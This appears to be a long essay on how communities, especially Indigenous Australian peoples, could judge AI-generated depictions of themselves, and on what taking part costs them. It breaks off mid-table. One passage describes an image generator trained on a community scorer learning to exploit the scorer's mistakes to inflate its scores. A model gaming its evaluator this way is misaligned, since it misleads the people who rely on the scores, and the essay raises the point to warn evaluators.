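Both methods require a community to show outsiders what a good depiction looks like. The disability organisations chose photographs of everyday life that they were happy to publish, and their contracts called for them to release the collections openly. A people that published images of a restricted ceremony would disclose it. It could instead write a rubric of prohibitions, such as "no image may show this type of mask", which reveals less than a description of the correct mask. Human judges would still have to assess some subjects.

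Outsiders also removed the most offensive pictures before the disability leads saw them, including blind people in blindfolds and people with dwarfism drawn as elves. Outsiders can recognise those insults but might not recognise that a sacred design on a beach towel is offensive. An Indigenous community would therefore probably have to do its own screening, which would expose some of its members to the material that screening is meant to spare them. Removing the most offensive pictures also left the scorers untested on the worst cases, which may be the ones a community most wants to catch.

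Oral knowledge raises a different problem, because whether a story is acceptable may depend on who is telling it, who taught them, who is listening and the time of year. The function φ(x, p) takes only an image and a prompt. If a story should be told only in winter, the same text could deserve a 5 in winter and a 1 in summer, but the scorer would give it the same mark in both. Engineers could add the date and other details as inputs, but a chatbot seldom has information about who is listening, and it did not learn the story from a teacher.

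A five-point scale also gives raters no way to say that a system should not exist. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants asked who an imaginary "AI Elder" would be accountable to. A scorer could rate what the persona says as accurate or respectful, and a developer might take a high score as permission to release it. The community would need to decide which subjects could be scored before anyone collected ratings.

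People's judgements also change. When the Kenyan lead rated images a second time, some scores fell because the lead noticed faults overlooked the first time, such as a missing guide-dog harness. The researchers think the lead had become more discerning. A scorer trained on the first ratings would keep the more lenient standard until someone retrained it. New image generators also make new kinds of mistakes. So a community would need to rate new images regularly and be able to retire a scorer that no longer reflected its views.

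Keeping control of a scorer is technically feasible for a community. Each Community Scorer took about two to three and a half hours to train on one high-end chip, which an Indigenous organisation could own or rent. The organisation could then score images on its own computers without sending its ratings to a company. The rubrics study used a commercial model as the judge, so a community that copied its method exactly would give its criteria to the company running that model.

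Legal control is harder. Choksi, Huda and colleagues helped the three disability organisations write licences for their photo libraries (*Terms of Care*, 2026). A worksheet let each organisation choose which uses to allow, including AI training and evaluation, and which to forbid, such as surveillance and pornography. The organisations still worried about how to monitor and enforce their terms. A licence for the library also might not cover a scorer, because the scorer contains none of the photographs. The Microsoft-led team has also released the leads' ratings so that others can build their own scorers.

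A developer would have good reason to use a scorer for training as well as testing. It could use the scorer to choose training images, or as a reward model, which scores a model's outputs during training so that the model learns to produce outputs that score well. This might give the community better pictures, but it could also help a company produce convincing imitations of a people's art. An agreement should therefore specify whether the developer may use the scores for training.

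Training an image generator on the scores would also make the scorer unreliable as a test. The generator can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, for example by adding a detail that always earns a 5, and its scores would then rise even if people in the community liked the pictures no better. To find out whether the pictures had improved, the community would need to rate a new set itself and withhold those ratings from the developer.

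## Who decides what counts as a harmful representation?

A community that rates images itself must decide who does the rating, and two sensible choices can produce opposite verdicts on the same image. A developer can apply its own list of harms, count the votes of a large pool of raters or ask individual community members. It can also consult someone with cultural authority, which is the standing under a community's own rules to speak about particular knowledge or permit its use. The right choice depends partly on the complaint, because people call representations harmful for different reasons.

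| Complaint | Australian example | What a judge would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | A generated First Nations man wears a Papuan headdress | Which people wear what |
| Stereotype | "An Aboriginal Australian's house" comes out as a hut | What the same tool draws for other Australians |
| Erasure | No picture of "an Australian mother" shows a First Nations woman | Who is missing from the whole set |
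| Restricted or sacred material | A fake rock painting of a creation spirit | Who may depict the spirit |
| Images of the dead | Family pictures that may draw on photographs of people who have died | Whose photographs the tool learned from, and what their families allow |
| Imitation of a people's voice | An invented Aboriginal presenter | Who made the presenter, and whom they answer to |

A well-informed outsider can often judge whether an output is factually wrong. Stereotypes and erasure usually show up only when someone compares many outputs. The complaints about sacred material, depictions of the dead and imitated voices are mainly about permission, and nobody can tell from the output alone whether permission was given.

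### Huts, headdresses and rock art

The most systematic Australian example is Leaver and Srdarov's *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, from Curtin University. In May 2024 they typed 55 short prompts into five image generators and kept the first images returned, about 700 in all. When asked for "an Australian's house", Meta AI generated a suburban brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it generated a grass-roofed hut on red dirt, with a fire pit in front and Aboriginal-style designs on the walls. The same contrast appeared in all five tools.

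On 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Leaver and Srdarov asked ChatGPT for both houses again. It produced a realistic red-brick home and a cartoonish outback hut under a dot-painted sky. This was only a spot check, with one picture per prompt, and it is now more than a year old, but it shows that a newer model could still repeat the stereotype.

Comparing the images generated with and without the word "Aboriginal" in the prompt exposes the problem. A rater who saw only the hut might reasonably think that some people live in huts. Most rating tasks present one image at a time, so raters would not see that adding the word had replaced a brick house, lawn and pool with a hut.

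Leaver and Srdarov chose not to publish the pictures of "typical Aboriginal Australian families" because they considered them racist and feared that the tools had drawn on images of people who had died. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities restrict the display of names and pictures of the dead, so Australian archives and broadcasters often give a warning first. The catalogue entry for *Relational futures*, a 2026 report on Indigenous people's views of AI, includes one. Such customs are hard to follow with generated images because a face may blend features from many photographs, so a publisher has no particular family to ask.

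Stasiuk and McMullan, in *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, discuss a report by the *National Indigenous Times* that Adobe's stock-photo site offered AI-generated pictures of supposed Indigenous Australians. Some had random body markings, although real markings carry meaning for the peoples who use them. The site also hosted AI-generated "Aboriginal artwork", and critics wondered whether artists had agreed to the use of their work in training. Stasiuk and McMullan saw another generator put a Papuan headdress on an elderly First Nations man. They call this "cultural flattening". Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a people and a place, but training images often lack labels identifying which of these peoples they show.

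Better labels might correct the headdress, but buyers would still be paying for pictures of Aboriginal people who don't exist. Hannah McGlade, a Kurin Minang Noongar woman and a senior Indigenous fellow at the UN human rights office, would not be satisfied by more accurate images. She told the newspaper that AI-generated images were "entirely inappropriate" as stock photographs of Indigenous people. Guenzler (2026) recalls her comments in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*.

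A more accurate imitation of sacred material can cause greater offence. Dirga (2025), in *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*, checked an image of a rock painting that several Facebook pages had presented as Wandjina, a creation spirit. Experts said the figure did not match traditional work in the region. A fact-checker can establish that, but the spirit's custodians decide whether anyone may make a new Wandjina image, and they might object more strongly to a convincing forgery.

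Erasure can also affect speakers. Cohen's *Indigenous Representation in Commercial Search* (2026) examines how Google answers questions about Aboriginal identities and histories, both in AI overviews and in the older boxes that quote one web page. She argues that direct answers separate knowledge from its context and the people who hold it. Even a fully correct answer could have this effect.

### The Bush Legend account

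In December 2025 an AI-generated presenter called Jarren began introducing Australian animals on social media pages named Bush Legend. He looked Aboriginal, sometimes wore ochre body paint, and spoke over didgeridoo music. By February 2026 the pages had 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026). Their creator, Keagan Mason, lives in New Zealand and charged subscribers about $3 a month.

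Accounts of the case differ on some facts. Guenzler described Mason as South African, while Mason says he is a New Zealander and has lived in New Zealand for over 30 years. Mason also says he always clearly labelled the content as digitally created. Te Ao Māori News' *No mob, no country* (2026) reported that the page description mentioned "AI-generated visuals". However, Guenzler found no AI label on the Facebook and Instagram posts, and reported that filters on the pages deleted comments saying the videos were AI-generated. In Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*, Tamika Worrell, an Indigenous studies scholar at Macquarie University whose family is from Gamilaroi Country, describes seeing AI watermarks or captions on some of the videos. Mason's claim that he always labelled the content clearly is therefore hard to accept, though a curious follower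 could have found out that the videos were AI-generated.

Mason's main defence is that the videos are about wildlife and do not speak for any cultural group. Worrell asks why, in that case, he needed the likeness of an Aboriginal man. Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, objected that digital stand-ins take space from real Indigenous rangers. Peter-Lucas Jones, head of Te Hiku Media, told the *New Zealand Herald* that good intentions made no difference, because "it's not their story to tell".

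Clearer labelling would have addressed the deception, but neither that nor correcting the animal facts would have addressed these other objections. Mason could not easily have obtained permission, because Jarren had no surname, no people and no Country. A persona assembled from many cultures does not belong to any community that could approve it, but it could offend members of any of those cultures.

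### Developers' lists of harms

The AI industry usually works from a taxonomy, a list of defined harms such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group. Raters or software check outputs against the definitions. This is quick, and evaluators can look for problems without waiting for people to complain. It works well in clear cases. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) gives the example of software that labels a photograph of a person of a particular race with the name of an animal. People can tell this is wrong without consulting that person's community.

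Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, object that these lists leave developers to decide which harms matter. Researchers tend to write a taxonomy for each type of system, such as image generators, speech generators or AI agents, instead of for each setting, such as schools or courts. This directs attention to faults that engineers can find by testing a model on its own. It also encourages developers to trade one harm against another as if all harms were of the same kind.

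One well-known taxonomy has entries for trust in information, community erasure, and intellectual property, and the fake Wandjina painting could plausibly go under any of them. Each suggests a different remedy. A developer worried about trust would label the picture as AI-generated. One worried about erasure might train the model on more genuine rock art, which the custodians might strongly oppose. One worried about property might offer payment. If the custodians hold that outsiders should not depict the spirit at all, only a refusal to generate the image would satisfy them.

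Berman and colleagues describe a similar conflict over language. Collecting more recordings is an obvious way to improve a model that performs badly in an Indigenous language, but some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about controlling how knowledge passes between generations than about having the technology. A taxonomy can list both concerns but cannot rank them for a particular community. Berman and colleagues would first set up representative governance, or use what already exists, and treat taxonomies as one input to it, though they leave the practical details to others.

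### Why a majority vote fails

A developer might hope to escape the charge of deciding alone by asking a large and varied group of people. Suppose 100 raters look at an image of an Aboriginal ceremony. Three belong to the community concerned, and all three object. Of the other 97, 10 per cent object:

3 + (0.10 × 97) = 3 + 9.7 = 12.7

So under 13 per cent of raters object, and a majority rule passes the image even though everyone from the community rejected it.

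Hiring more raters would not help. With 10,000 raters in the same proportions, 300 members and 970 others would object, which is still 12.7 per cent. If every member and 10 per cent of outsiders object, members would have to fill at least 45 of the 100 places for objectors to form a majority. Averaging scores also hides the members' objection. If the three members give the image 1 out of 5 and everyone else gives it an average of 4, the overall score is 3.91.

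Lowering the threshold is not much better. A rule that blocked any image with more than 11 per cent of raters objecting would catch this one. But the number of outsiders who object would typically vary by chance by about three from one panel of 100 to the next, which is as large as the community's entire contribution. The rule would therefore block many harmless pictures and pass many harmful ones. Very small peoples would often have no say, because if a people makes up one in a thousand of the pool, about nine in ten panels of 100 will include none of its members.

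*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* offers some evidence on this point, although it involved disability organisations and no Indigenous people. One of its automatic metrics, HPSv2, was trained on a very large number of human choices between images, so it approximates the taste of a broad pool of people. When it ranked pictures of the three communities, its rankings matched those of the community leads on 51% to 59% of pairs, little better than guessing. Some of the disagreement may arise because the pool was choosing attractive pictures, whereas the leads were judging how the pictures represented their communities.

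Broad voting can catch insults that most people recognise, and it prevents a handful of raters from blocking images for reasons nobody else shares. It is also a reasonable way to find out how the general public will interpret a picture, which is relevant to whether a stereotype will spread.

### Asking members one by one

The simplest fix is to report the community's answers separately from other raters' answers. A developer learns far more from "three out of three community members objected" than from "12.7 per cent of raters objected". Three people are too few to rely on, so the developer might recruit 30 members and count their votes.

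This works best for stereotypes and insults, because members know what it is like to be targeted by them. It works less well when members differ in what they know, as the Hawaiʻi educators did over the pineapple puzzle. Online platforms also usually take a rater's word about ancestry, and some people falsely claim an Indigenous identity.

Counting votes within the community can also repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an image misuses a design that belongs to one family, and two of the 30 raters come from that family. If both object, along with 10 per cent of the other 28, there are 4.8 objections out of 30, or 16 per cent, and the image passes again. The result would be similar if only two raters had been taught what a ceremonial object means.

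Letting any single objection block an image would protect the family, but it would also let any rater veto any picture, and somebody would eventually veto an ordinary photograph of a classroom. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would need to know which objectors had a special right to be heard, which a count of individuals doesn't show.

### Authorities that a community recognises

A people's own rules often determine who may decide whether a representation is harmful. Custodians may control a sacred image, a family may control photographs of its dead, and a council may control the lessons in a local school. Consulting these authorities respects the difference between disliking a picture and having the standing to forbid it. This may be the only workable method for restricted knowledge, since a panel of ordinary members might include people who should not see the material.

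An outsider has to know which authority to approach, and a community may recognise more than one. In British Columbia, elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en signed agreements for a gas pipeline that the nation's hereditary chiefs opposed. The councils operate under a Canadian statute, while the chiefs' authority comes from Wet'suwet'en law. A developer that wanted approval for a model could rely on whichever body was more willing, as the pipeline company did. Asking the community how it decides such questions is safer than asking a government for a list of contacts, but community members may disagree about the answer.

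Recognised authorities can also leave out some of their own people. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a woman challenged her tribe's rule granting membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe, but not to the children of women who did. The US Supreme Court held that she could not bring the challenge in federal court, so the rule stood. The decision protected the Pueblo's self-government but left her children outside the group whose views the tribe's institutions represent. Some Aboriginal peoples reserve certain knowledge for women, so even a recognised male elder would be the wrong person to rule on a picture of it.

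Urban and younger members may have a different complaint. Elders in a home territory might approve a careful picture of a ceremony. A young Aboriginal lawyer in Sydney might agree that the picture is correct and still object that AI tools never show Aboriginal people in an office. The elders' approval settles whether the tool may show the ceremony, but not how often it should show ceremonies. Evaluators can easily miss members who live far from home, for much the same reasons that research approval is difficult outside tribal jurisdiction.

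Neighbouring nations can also share authority over an image. The Worrorra, Ngarinyin and Wunambal peoples of the Kimberley are all custodians of the Wandjina, so one of them could not license an image on behalf of the other two. And no single nation could have approved Jarren, who was supposed to pass as Aboriginal without belonging to a particular nation.

A recognised authority is still no worse than a crowd of strangers, which has no standing at all. But a developer should ask who has authority over the particular thing in the picture, instead of looking for one body to approve everything. The developer should also record dissenting opinions with the verdict. If an authority accepts an image but most of the younger women it consulted do not, a record that says only "approved" omits information that the next evaluator will need.

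### One rater for a whole community

The Community Scorers team relied on community authority more than most teams do. One designated lead from each disability organisation supplied every rating used to train that organisation's scorer. The researchers drew on Steve Coyne's distinction between three reasons for using human ratings: to extend the developer's own judgement, to gather evidence of what people think, or to have a rater exercise authority on behalf of a group. Gathering evidence requires many raters, but one person can exercise authority if the group has given it to them.

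The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments shows how a lead could acquire that authority. It represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. The work began with a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments. The lead then visited schools in cities and the countryside and consulted more than 50 people about which photographs showed them as they wished to be seen. This took three months, and the lead rated AI-generated images only afterwards. The researchers argue that the ratings therefore reflect priorities the community had negotiated. Using a single rater also avoids the averaging that overrode the three objectors in the voting example.

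There is good reason to be uneasy about this arrangement. The people consulted were a small fraction of the learners, and they discussed real photographs, while the lead alone judged the generated ones. The leads volunteered from organisations that had signed paid contracts for the research. An advocacy organisation may have its own priorities, such as showing successful students to attract support for education. Those priorities may well be right, but a blind person tired of inspirational pictures would have no way to record that in the data.

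The lead's ratings also changed noticeably over six months. If several people had rated the images, researchers could compare such changes with the differences between raters. Because the dataset has only one score for each image, they cannot do this or tell whether the community disagrees about an image. A community that liked this method could ask a second person to rate a sample independently, publish the reasons for any disagreement, and limit how long one lead serves. This would be more work for its members, but it would show whether the lead's judgement was widely shared.

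For an Indigenous nation, the lead would also need standing under the nation's own rules. Someone can learn a lot about what people want in three months of consultation without becoming a custodian of a story.

### Experts standing in for Inuit communities

Researchers can also ask experts who know a community well to judge on its behalf. Azin, Caudill and colleagues did this in *IKTRACE* (2026) when they built a system that searches academic papers for descriptions of Indigenous knowledge. One aim was to see whether papers portray Indigenous communities as contributors to research or as passive subjects. Inuit partners had told the team that data sovereignty includes control over how writers portray them.

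Inuit played a substantial part in the early stages. The Carleton University team had worked with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, an Inuit organisation, for over a decade. At a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, in January 2024, Inuit participants explained what the animals mean to their culture and livelihoods. Researchers and community members then developed a taxonomy together, by phone and online, until December 2025. Its nine domains include governance, food and cultural materials. Inuit partners defined terms from within their own knowledge system. The taxonomy covers knowledge rather than harms, but it answers part of Berman and colleagues' criticism because developers did not write it alone.

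The system processed 417 documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages, and picked out more than 100,000 names and terms. One expert with close ties to Indigenous partners checked a fifth of them and accepted 94.87 per cent of those. Three other reviewers, two professors and a doctoral student who work closely with Indigenous communities, assessed 105 passages. They judged that the system had put 68 (65 per cent) in the correct category and that 82 (78 per cent) would be useful to communities.

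The acceptance rate shows that most of what the system found was relevant, but not how much it missed. Each reviewer saw a different set of 35 passages, so nobody can tell how often they would have agreed. The usefulness figure is academics' prediction of what communities would want. Azin and colleagues call the results evidence of "community relevance", which is generous because community members have not yet judged the passages. They do say that experts did the validation and that community-led validation is the next phase.

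Having experts review the material first was defensible because the documents were already public and the reviewers could remove obvious mistakes before anyone asked Elders to read anything. The experts also made useful suggestions, such as recording how much an Indigenous community had contributed to each paper. But their review may end up being the only one, because the team has already put datasets and code online, and others can use the expert-approved version before any Inuit body has accepted or rejected it.

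### Social standing instead of accuracy

Engelmann and Susser think a portrayal is unjust when it helps to lower a group's standing in society, whether or not it is accurate. They think much of the argument over who can define an accurate portrayal therefore starts from the wrong question. They borrow their test from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires arrangements that let all adults deal with one another as peers. For this, people need enough money and resources, and a society whose established norms do not treat some kinds of people as worth less.

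An accurate representation can still be harmful. Safiya Noble found that image searches for doctors once returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but they also strengthened the association between women and the lower-status job. An inaccurate representation may do no damage to anyone's standing, and Engelmann and Susser would not call that an injustice.

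Fraser says that norms can lower a group's standing either by exaggerating its differences or by ignoring what is distinctive about it. The Australian images do both, since the hut exaggerates difference and the Papuan headdress ignores the distinctions between peoples. The test also applies to Bush Legend, where accuracy was not the issue. Worrell read comments that praised Jarren while denigrating real Indigenous people. If that reaction was common, a cheerful, likeable character was lowering the standing of the people he resembled.

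The argument changes what an evaluator should do when a community is divided. Suppose half of a group of Aboriginal raters like a picture of a man in body paint and half object. Averaging their scores gives a middling score that describes nobody's opinion. Engelmann and Susser would instead ask each side how the picture affects people's ability to take part in society as equals. The answer may depend on where the picture appears. It might be welcome on a page about a particular ceremony but damaging as the standard response to the prompt "an Aboriginal man". In that case the two halves may not disagree, and the developer could satisfy both.

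Sometimes one part of the community wants a portrayal that would subordinate another. Fraser's test applies within groups as well as between them, so Engelmann and Susser would reject a demand for recognition that lowered the standing of, for example, the group's women. Neither a recognised authority nor a majority of members would therefore automatically have the final say. Dissenters would have to show how the portrayal harms their standing, and its supporters would have to answer them.

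However, the test does not specify who makes the final decision. Engelmann and Susser insist that no metric can calculate equal standing and that people must settle such questions through public argument, but a company still needs an answer before it releases a system. If "the public" means everyone in Australia, Aboriginal people are a small minority in the debate, much like the three raters in the pool of 100. A minority can persuade a majority with good arguments even when it cannot outvote it, but the majority may not listen.

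The test also works poorly for restricted knowledge. A beautiful and respectful image of a secret object might raise outsiders' opinion of a people while breaking that people's law. Engelmann and Susser write about social groups in general, for whom equal participation in a shared society is a natural goal, but Indigenous peoples often also want to govern themselves. Glen Coulthard, a Yellowknives Dene political theorist, argued in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) that seeking recognition from a colonial state tends to leave the state's power intact. Letting outsiders overrule a nation's authorities whenever they judged its customs unequal would take back a power that self-determination is supposed to give the nation. Yet without any outside review, a woman in the position of the Santa Clara plaintiff would have no recourse beyond the nation's own authorities.

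Social standing is most useful as a test for stereotypes, erasure and invented personas, which do harm by shaping what the wider public thinks. It is a poor substitute for permission when a people's own rules govern the material.

### What people said about an "AI Elder"

Worrell and her Macquarie colleague Bronwyn Carlson asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI that imitates an Elder's authority. They report that their Indigenous-led project, Relational Futures, gathered 36 survey responses and held yarning circles with 22 people. They used AI to make a picture of an "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asked whether such an Elder could be useful, for example in reconnecting people to their culture.

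Participants bluntly questioned whom it would answer to. Carlson and Worrell quote one who said that AI sometimes misses the emotional weight of First Nations experience, and that cultural authority "must always sit with mob, not technology". ("Mob" is an Aboriginal English word for one's people.)

The picture showed an AI-generated Indigenous man, like those on Adobe's site and the Bush Legend pages. But Indigenous researchers had made this one, told participants it was AI-generated, and used it to ask them whether such images should exist.

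The findings are preliminary and come from a small number of people. Carlson and Worrell do not report how many participants rejected the Elder outright or whether any welcomed it. The strongest case for such a tool would probably come from people whose families lost their connection to community through forced removal and who have no Elder to ask. A study that recruited them might find more interest, or stronger objections to being offered a machine instead of a person.

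Participants generally had little trust in AI, and many were willing to refuse to use it. They worried that governments would use it to fill gaps in underfunded services. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) therefore calls for clear limits on AI in care and formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people in AI governance. But one participant's biggest concern was "that we get left behind". This person saw both benefits and threats in AI, and thought existing inequalities would carry over into the systems unless Indigenous people helped design and train them.

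## What does taking part cost a community?

Indigenous people who help design and train AI systems give up time, and may also give up privacy, goodwill among neighbours, and other work. A fee for each workshop makes up for only part of this. It doesn't replace the lessons children miss when their language teacher spends a week rating a chatbot, or repair an organiser's reputation if the company ignores the results.

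### Hours and work left undone

The most detailed account of the time taking part requires comes from disability organisations, not Indigenous ones. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three organisations built the photo libraries behind the Community Scorers. One lead from each organisation worked on the project three days a week for three months, or about 39 days each. The leads attended webinars, gave interviews, tried out new software, and explained the project to their members. They also had to keep each library balanced across its themes, which they found slow and mentally tiring.

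Members gave time as well. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments held a full-day workshop for 16 people. If the day lasted eight hours, it took 128 hours of members' time, not counting travel. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature held 37 individual interviews and two 90-minute group sessions of nine people each.

A community that tries out a new method does some of the work of developing it, and later users get the improved version. The researchers first asked the leads to draw boxes around the important parts of each photograph. The leads were unsure what would matter to an AI system and labelled irrelevant things such as a wall clock, so the researchers narrowed the task and allowed no more than five boxes per picture.

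The value of an hour also depends on who gives it. Suppose a fluent speaker of an endangered language gives up 36 one-hour lessons with a class of ten children to work on an AI evaluation. The children lose 360 hours of learning between them. A fee might fully compensate the teacher, but it would not replace the lessons unless someone else could teach the class.

The burden on each person depends on how many people are able to do the work. If 500 adults shared 700 hours of work, each would give less than an hour and a half, but if only five elders know the material, each would have to give 140 hours. Evaluations of ceremonies, old stories or dialects will tend to fall on a few people, some of them frail. Adding younger raters would not help if they lack the knowledge or standing to judge.

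### Distress, disclosure and conflict

People who check an AI system for harmful outputs usually have to look at them. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the team tried to spare the leads the worst images by screening them first. It ran a prompt up to ten times to get an image that was not offensive. If all ten attempts failed, it picked one of the images at random, as long as it was not sexual or violent. A lead could therefore still see an offensive image, and whoever did the screening saw all of them.

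Explaining why an output is harmful can also cause distress. The educators on Oʻahu who objected to the pineapple puzzle had to talk about the colonisation of Hawaiʻi in front of researchers from outside the culture. This may only irritate some people, but it could be painful for someone whose family lost its land or whose grandparents were punished for speaking their language.

The disability leads also had to address worries about disclosure, because their contracts called for the organisations to release the photographs openly. Members feared that bullies would misuse the pictures and that their own faces would be recognisable in AI-generated images. The Kenyan vision impairment organisation discussed whether the owner of a group photograph could consent for everyone in it. Its members decided to leave out pictures that showed strangers and to ask relatives and others they knew for consent.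 The American organisation used childhood photographs donated by adults, so it did not have to ask guardians for consent.

These questions would be harder for an Indigenous community if a photograph showed a ceremony or someone who had died. How much people disclose also depends little on how long the task takes. An elder who spends ten minutes correcting a chatbot's story may reveal more than a colleague who spends a month rating pictures of classrooms, and paying the elder later can't make the story private again.

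Asking for a single community view can also start arguments. At the Kenyan workshop, Nairobi residents feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but recognised that leaving those pictures out would exclude rural members. The lead proposed consulting rural members and holding another workshop if the disagreement continued. The organisers had assumed that blind people did not farm, but the lead met many blind farmers on his visits and added farming to the library.

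The lead had to manage the argument, although it improved the library. If the argument had gone badly, he would still have had to work with the people involved after the researchers left. Similarly, in an Indigenous community, the question of who may approve a test could worsen an existing dispute between an elected council and hereditary leaders.

### Consultation fatigue, cultural load and epistemic burden

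Consultation fatigue is the exhaustion and withdrawal that follow repeated requests for a community's time and knowledge. In a 2008 article based on interviews with researchers, the sociologist Tom Clark examined a related problem, "research fatigue". He linked it to practical burdens such as time, and to the lack of any visible change. The number of requests is therefore only part of the problem, and a community might turn down even a second study if the first achieved nothing.

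Cultural load is an Australian term for the extra work that falls on Indigenous people because they are Indigenous, often in their workplaces. In the United States, the psychologist Amado Padilla described a similar problem among ethnic minority academics in 1994 and called it "cultural taxation". A university's only Aboriginal computer scientist, for example, might be asked to join every AI project that concerns Aboriginal people, on top of her own research. Her home community might receive none of these requests, so counting only requests to communities would miss her extra work.

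In *Getting Ourselves Together*, Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) define epistemic burden as what happens when privileged people demand that oppressed people educate them, in a way that benefits the privileged and adds to the burdens of the oppressed. They describe three possible results. Marginalised people spend energy on teaching they could have used for themselves or their communities. Their listeners may respond with hostility and call them angry or unreasonable. If the teaching succeeds, the listeners may get the credit for caring about injustice, while nobody recognises the people who taught them.

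Pierre and colleagues are particularly critical of projects that ask people to turn painful experiences into data so that others will believe them. Their argument draws on two of their own past projects with American groups that campaign against police brutality, not on work with Indigenous peoples. But an AI evaluation can easily make the same demand. A developer may treat one elder's objection as an anecdote and ask for 200 rated examples before accepting that there is a problem. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) repeats the criticism that participants have to educate researchers as well as take part in the research, and proposes that researchers respect participants as people who produce knowledge.

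Some teaching is unavoidable, because an outsider cannot evaluate a culture without learning about it, but outsiders can learn some things without the community's help. Historians have written a great deal about Hawaiʻi's pineapple plantations, so a developer does not need a teacher to explain them. The teachers' reasons for wanting to know who taught an author would have been much harder to find in a library, so asking about those was a better use of the teachers' time, provided they were willing to answer.

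### How often do communities get asked?

Health research has better evidence on burden than AI evaluation does. *Researchers’ self‐reported adherence to ethical principles* (Booth, Bryant and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Journal of Australia*) reports a survey of researchers in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. Of the 391 people who completed the main questions between August 2022 and May 2023, 70 were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The survey then included an open question about what would improve research, which 370 people answered.

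The survey's appendix, *Supplementary methods and results* (2025), counts 11 of those answers, about 3 per cent, under "burden". This figure does not measure the share of communities that are overburdened, because the question did not mention burden and people raised it only if it came to mind. In addition, most respondents were non-Indigenous researchers, who send requests to communities and may never learn what answering them involves.

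Another 11 answers were about access to Aboriginal researchers and communities. One non-Aboriginal researcher wrote that the few Indigenous researchers they knew were short of time and rarely replied, and asked, "How can we engage if they are too busy to engage". Another respondent wanted a register of volunteers to contact. A third described communities as "over-engaged and exhausted". All three may have been describing the same shortage of people, which someone waiting for a reply can mistake for a lack of interest.

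One respondent suggested making it obvious when a community had already been asked to join 159 projects, a number chosen for effect. Someone who asks for two hours of an elder's time may consider it a small favour and have no way to find out how many other people have asked for the same.

Survey respondents' answers included 45 calls for more flexible timetables and 28 for more funding. One senior researcher complained that certain partnership grants rely on the partners to contribute cash or staff time, which leaves less to pay community members. The survey also asked how well each researcher's latest project had followed 15 principles, including paying sitting fees, which compensate people for attending meetings. Of the 391 respondents, 95 gave no usable answer about sitting fees, more than for any other principle. Booth and colleagues treated "I am unaware" as a missing answer, so some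 of the 95 probably did not know how well their project had paid these fees.

Demand for communities' time has probably grown. Booth and colleagues report that the number of publications on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health doubled in a decade. Australia's main medical research funder spent over A$560 million on this research between 2014 and 2023, according to Collis and Kennedy's *Keeping Research on Track?* (2025). A second government fund has committed more than A$160 million. These totals cover the whole field and don't measure how much reached communities. A grant that pays for three new university researchers but no extra staff at an Aboriginal health service could easily add to the service's workload.

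Kelsey Wrightson, of the Dechinta Centre for Research and Learning in the Northwest Territories, told the Canadian House of Commons science committee that Indigenous organisations constantly receive requests to partner or consult on research grants but don't get the stable resources to do so properly, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She added that the federal agencies' rules restrict which grants Indigenous organisations can use and what they can spend the money on. She gave no figures in this part of her evidence, so it doesn't show how large the problem is.

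AI evaluators are adding to these requests. CSIRO's workshops on AI in health, for instance, included executives, clinicians and IT staff, some from Aboriginal-run health services that also deal with medical researchers. An AI company may think its request is the first because nobody has asked about chatbots before, but the manager who receives it sees one more request for staff time.

### How communities lose trust

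Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have reason to be wary of research before an AI company contacts them. Collis, a Gomeroi woman, and Kennedy, a Wiradjuri woman, recall that researchers measured skulls, disturbed buried remains and took blood without consent. Their project began with Kennedy's experience of unethical research in her own community. Their section on Yarrabah, an Aboriginal community in Queensland, is titled "Our people are always getting researched".

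Even a respectful project can damage trust if nothing comes of it. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, only 86 of the 391 researchers (22 per cent) rated their own latest project excellent at turning findings into policy or practice, the lowest figure for any of the 15 principles. AI evaluators are often less able than health researchers to get their findings acted on, because they seldom control the model they test.

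The person who introduced the researchers to the community takes much of the risk. Members of the American dwarfism organisation asked their lead how the project would describe their photographs and whether the researchers would choose the words. She could reassure them because the organisation had chosen the words itself. If a company later used the pictures in a way members hated, they would probably complain to her first.

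### What AI studies paid

AI researchers have paid very different amounts for similar work. Zhao and colleagues gave 22 teachers on Oʻahu a $40 gift card each for a one-hour workshop, or $880 in total. That sum did not cover the preparation, in which educators in Hawaiʻi commented on the examples in two feedback sessions and a local education organisation helped to recruit the teachers.

Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees in India for hour-long workshops. At roughly the exchange rate of the time, about 110 rupees to the pound, 500 rupees was worth around £4.50, so the UK participants received more than 16 times as much. Around 30 rupees buy in India what a pound buys in the UK, according to World Bank estimates. Adjusted for this difference in prices, the Indian payment was worth about £17, and the UK payment was still more than four times as large.

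| Project | Who took part | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oʻahu workshops | 22 public school teachers, some of them Native Hawaiian | One hour each | $40 gift card each |
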